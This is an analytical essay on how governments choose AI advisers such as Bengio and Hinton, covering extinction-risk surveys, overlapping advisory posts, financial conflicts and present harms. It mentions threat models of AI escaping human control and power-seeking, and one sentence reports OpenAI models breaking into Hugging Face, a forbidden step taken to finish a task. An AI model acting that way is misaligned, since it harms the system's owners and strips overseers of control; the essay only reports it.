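Governments have relied on Bengio for two assessments of AI and on Hinton for private briefings, trusting computer scientists to judge how AI will affect society. Critics doubt that building neural networks qualifies anyone to make that judgment. They also complain that governments can pick whichever expert suits them, that the same few people hold too many posts, and that many of these advisers have money or a career at stake.

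### Building AI and predicting its effects

Hinton puts the chance that AI will escape human control and wipe out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent, according to Freedom Bunker. Jensen Huang, co-founder of the chip maker Nvidia, told the journalist Ezra Klein in September 2026 that such a figure had no basis in research. "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific," he said, as Scribner (2026) reports in *Enough predictions*.

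Hinton largely agrees about the number, having told CNN a month earlier that such estimates were a "wild guess" because nobody has enough evidence to calculate one. But Huang has also said that there is a "0% chance" of the world ending by 2030 (CBS News, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*). Hinton thinks this confidence is misplaced because nobody can calculate the risks of a technology that has never existed before (Geo.tv, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning*, 2026). If nobody can measure the risk, zero is as much a guess as 10 per cent, and a government would lose more by wrongly assuming zero than by wrongly assuming a risk exists.

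Hinton has been wrong before when making predictions outside neural networks. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. The Chinese news site Wallstreetcn reports Huang's argument that AI has instead helped radiologists handle more cases, which brings hospitals more income and has increased demand for radiologists. Hinton was right that networks would get good at reading scans. But radiologists do much more than read scans, and his expertise in neural networks gave him little insight into how hospitals work.

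Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that people who expect AI to transform society and people who doubt it mostly disagree about matters that no technical result can settle, such as how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict and whether progress accelerates or eventually levels off. Confident forecasts have been wrong in both directions. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from coal mining to predict that technological progress would rise towards infinity by 2025. In 2005 Theodore Modis, a critic of such forecasts, fitted a flattening curve to internet use and expected it to settle at around 72 per cent, but it has since reached about 92 per cent in the United States. Hinton has attributed the split between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and said that he was "mildly depressed".

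This argument is strongest for forecasts decades ahead. Over a year or two, measurement is a better guide than historical analogy. Fisher and Severini thought in January 2025 that technological growth from AI might soon slow. They may still be right about the economy, but Britain's AI Security Institute has since found that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete is doubling faster than before. People who design such tests have knowledge that historians lack, but they have no special insight into how companies, courts or voters will react.

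Designing a policy takes yet another kind of knowledge. According to McCurry, Hinton acknowledged in Dublin that he was no policy expert but still urged global regulation. A scientist can reasonably report a danger without knowing the remedy, but Hinton's Nobel Prize is no reason for officials to give his proposed remedy extra weight. Europe's code of practice is a better model, because Bengio drafted it alongside governance specialists such as Marietje Schaake and Markus Anderljung.

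The technical research behind the advice needs more checking than it gets. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations properly, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main result. Navaie coded the papers alone, and with such a small sample the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28 per cent, which would still be low for a field whose findings reach prime ministers. Government institutes could improve the advice more by repeating important experiments than by adding another well-known researcher to a board.

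### What other researchers think

Experts disagree so widely about AI risk that a government that wants a particular answer can usually find a distinguished scientist to give it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts LeCun, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at effectively zero, with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99 per cent. Newsom, for example, chose Li to help lead California's study after vetoing a bill she had opposed.

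*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects more estimates from that autumn. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, thinks the chance of extinction within a decade is above 10 per cent. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before joining Britain's institute, says about 50 per cent, without giving a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These numbers are not directly comparable because the three men were answering different questions.

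Surveys give a better idea of how an adviser's views compare with those of the field. The research group AI Impacts asks researchers who have published at leading AI venues how likely they think AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the group's 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. The 1,321 who answered this version of the question gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

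AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a median of 10 per cent and a mean of 18.3 per cent, from a sample of 1,580. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave the worst outcomes at least a 10 per cent chance, and 26 per cent gave them at least a 25 per cent chance. The median doubled from 5 per cent, but a modest change of opinion can cause that because people tend to answer in round numbers. The mean rose by only about two points.

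Only about 10 per cent of the people AI Impacts invited to its survey replied. The sample probably included too few employees of the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues the survey draws on. The answers also predate the incidents of 2026. One result depended heavily on how the question was worded. Respondents gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but they didn't expect an even chance of machines being able to automate every occupation until 2098. Because these events are so similar and the dates are 56 years apart, the respondents probably had no firm forecast of either.

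AI Impacts' *FAQ* attributes some of the criticism to misunderstandings, and attributes those partly to the group's own terse account of an earlier survey. One clear strength of the group's method is that it invites authors regardless of their views on risk. By contrast, the audience at a public event on the subject at Harvard had chosen to come, and their median answer to nearly the same question was between 40 and 60 per cent before anyone had spoken.

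The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly, and the average answer was 23 per cent. The institute first reported this as the probability of rapid progress, and corrected the wording after critics objected, according to *Introducing LEAP*. More usefully, the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes putting the same questions about catastrophe to AI experts, the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. Comparing the three groups over time should help show whether technical knowledge makes for better forecasts.

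Field tried to explain the disagreement with a 2025 survey. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and received 111 replies. The respondents who worried least about catastrophe were also the least familiar with concepts from AI safety research. Beliefs fell into two clusters, with some respondents seeing AI as a tool people could always switch off and others expecting advanced systems to develop drives of their own. Of all respondents, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though 43 per cent also thought people generally overstate those risks.

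Field's survey cannot establish that Bengio and Hinton's opponents disagree with them because they haven't read about AI safety. People who are already worried are more likely to read about it. Roughly ten respondents were safety researchers, mostly recruited through the Cambridge fellowship to which Field belonged, and even a group that small could strengthen the link between familiarity and worry. The most worried respondents were also slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning, so a critic could argue that they worry because they know less about it. The abstract says 21 per cent of respondents had heard of "instrumental convergence", but that figure looks wrong, because Field's table shows that at least 37 per cent knew a little about it.

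Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI agents with very different goals would all seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. Field treats it as a basic concept, but philosophers dispute it, so a researcher can know it well and remain unworried. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that power would be useful to many agents, but notes that money would be useful to him and he still doesn't rob banks. An agent would have to want power enough to disempower humanity for it, and he finds no good argument that most agents would. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face did take a forbidden step to finish a task, but disempowering humanity would be far more extreme.

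The news site Cybernews ran a newer and even smaller poll, questioning 103 AI researchers from 1 to 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that almost 40 per cent wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which appears to describe the same poll, says that more than half wanted to slow or stop that development. About 64 per cent found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, but nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

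These surveys show that many researchers are seriously concerned but few are nearly certain of disaster, which should help a minister notice when an adviser presents a personal estimate as the view of the field. The surveys do not establish how large the risk is.

### One adviser, many posts

Bengio has held six international advisory posts since 2023, as well as two federal ones in Canada.

| Post | Who chose him | From |
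|---|---|---|
| Member of the UN Scientific Advisory Board | The UN secretary-general | 2023 |
| Member of the Frontier AI Taskforce's advisory board | The British government | 2023 |
| Chair of the International AI Safety Report | The British government | 2023 |
| Chair of a working group on the EU code of practice | The European Commission's AI Office | 2024 |
| Member of an alignment research fund's advisory board | A British-led group of funders | 2025 |
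| Co-chair of the UN scientific panel on AI | The panel's members, after the General Assembly appointed them | 2026 |

The taskforce board and the drafting of the code have ended, so Bengio did not hold all six posts at once. But each post probably helped him get the next. Britain cited his membership of the UN board as a credential when it announced that he would chair the safety report. Officials who choose an adviser because other officials already have may never consider who else could do the job.

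Christiano, Nitarshan Rajkumar and Rishi Bommasani have also each worked on frontier AI for more than one government or international body. Hinton, Bengio and the California adviser Dawn Song co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, among others. Co-authors can disagree about a lot, but a government that consulted those six separately would be hearing from people who had already worked out a position together.

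Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe the wider AI safety community in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024) as a set of overlapping groups, many with roots in effective altruism. They say these groups recruit through web forums, career advice and prize competitions, and that their members then spread into companies, universities and policy organisations. They argue that this gives the community a continuing influence on debates about AI. The campaign group The Citizens found similar links in the British taskforce in 2023. David Krueger had studied under Bengio and received more than $2 million from funders associated with effective altruism. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Christiano worked for OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with its executive director.

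The field was tiny in 2023, so governments had few advisers to choose from, and the circle they drew on includes critics such as Arvind Narayanan. But scarcity becomes a weaker defence of relying on that circle every year as more people enter the field. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts for a single study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

The greatest danger in a small circle of advisers is that governments count the same opinion twice. The 18-month timeline that Hinton planned to give the EU's leaders came from Christiano's lectures. Hinton had every right to change his mind, but anyone who heard both men was hearing one forecast, repeated by a Nobel laureate. According to Știrile ProTV, The Telegraph describes Hinton as an unofficial adviser to the British government, so British officials may have heard the same forecast.

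### Shares, salaries and grants

Bengio's laboratory, LawZero, expects public money from Canada and Germany, but he had commercial ties long before that. The Citizens lists $10 million that Google had pledged or given since 2016 to Mila, the institute he founded. He also co-founded Element AI, which the software company ServiceNow bought for $230 million in 2020. ServiceNow agreed to pay $10 million to key employees, including Bengio. He stayed on as a research adviser, and ServiceNow sold its software to British public bodies while he sat on the taskforce's board. Google's funding does not seem to have made him more favourable to the company, since he went on to ask for licences and audits for companies like it. The ServiceNow link mattered less because the board dealt with frontier models, but the government should still have disclosed it.

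Christiano's position is more awkward. If he still advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation while sitting on the OpenAI Foundation's board, he has a role on both sides of the government's tests of OpenAI's models.

People who call the risk overstated have at least as much at stake. Demand for AI chips has made Nvidia worth $5.3 trillion. When CBS News asked Jensen Huang, its chief executive, why Americans should trust him on safety, he replied that Nvidia's success depended on the industry deploying its products safely. Any AI company could make the same argument, including those whose warnings he rejects.

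Disclosure rules vary widely. The EU's AI Act requires every expert on its scientific panel to make a public declaration of interests. Britain's statement of October 2023 made Ian Hogarth and his department responsible for identifying and dealing with the chair's conflicts, and The Citizens asked why the statement did not mention the other members. Canada's law generally does not cover outside advisers, and the UN panel issued its July 2026 report without publishing any declarations. The European rule is the best of these because it lets outsiders compare advisers' advice with their interests without relying on the government that appointed them, and the other bodies could easily adopt it.

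### Present harms and resilience

The Citizens also accused the taskforce of prioritising "a far-off apocalypse" over harms AI was already causing, such as biased decisions and election disinformation. Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* similarly argue that speculation about the future distracts from discrimination, privacy and labour rights.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings about catastrophe distract the public from present harms in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments with a total of 10,800 people, headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. This is good evidence about public opinion but weaker evidence about governments, which have limited staff and time. Official documents give the critics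 more support. The 2026 safety report dropped its sections on bias and privacy, and the drafters of Europe's code stopped treating large-scale discrimination as a separate category. Britain also closed its older advisory board, which had concentrated on AI already in use, as it built up the taskforce.

Experts do not divide neatly into two camps. In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked their panel to rate 24 risks over the next five years, then showed panellists each other's reasons and let them revise their answers. The five risks they rated most severe included dangerous AI capabilities and cyberattacks, as well as false information and the concentration of power. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if governments and companies carried on as usual. Even with practical safeguards, it put five risks above 10 per cent, including unemployment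 and inequality, and environmental harm.

These percentages are less alarming than they sound, because a loss of $100 billion counted as a catastrophe just as a million deaths did. The ranking is more useful than the percentages. It suggests that a government could work on several of these problems without first deciding whether AI might cause extinction. The panel also thought that users and the public were the most vulnerable, and that developers and governments had the most responsibility. Users and the public have had few seats on the bodies that advise on frontier AI.

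Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, offer a way to act despite the disagreement. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think that people and organisations will change more slowly and so determine how quickly its effects arrive. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that superintelligence will follow. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They therefore want governments to reform institutions, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

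All three have advised governments or worked on the international safety report, but their argument implies that governments need a different kind of adviser. Someone who has kept a hospital running through a cyberattack may know more about resilience than a Turing Award winner. If Christiano's three-year forecast is right, there may be too little time for such reforms, and they would not stop a system that had already escaped human control. But preparing hospitals to work without their computers is worthwhile even if he is wrong, and ministers can start before the scientists agree.
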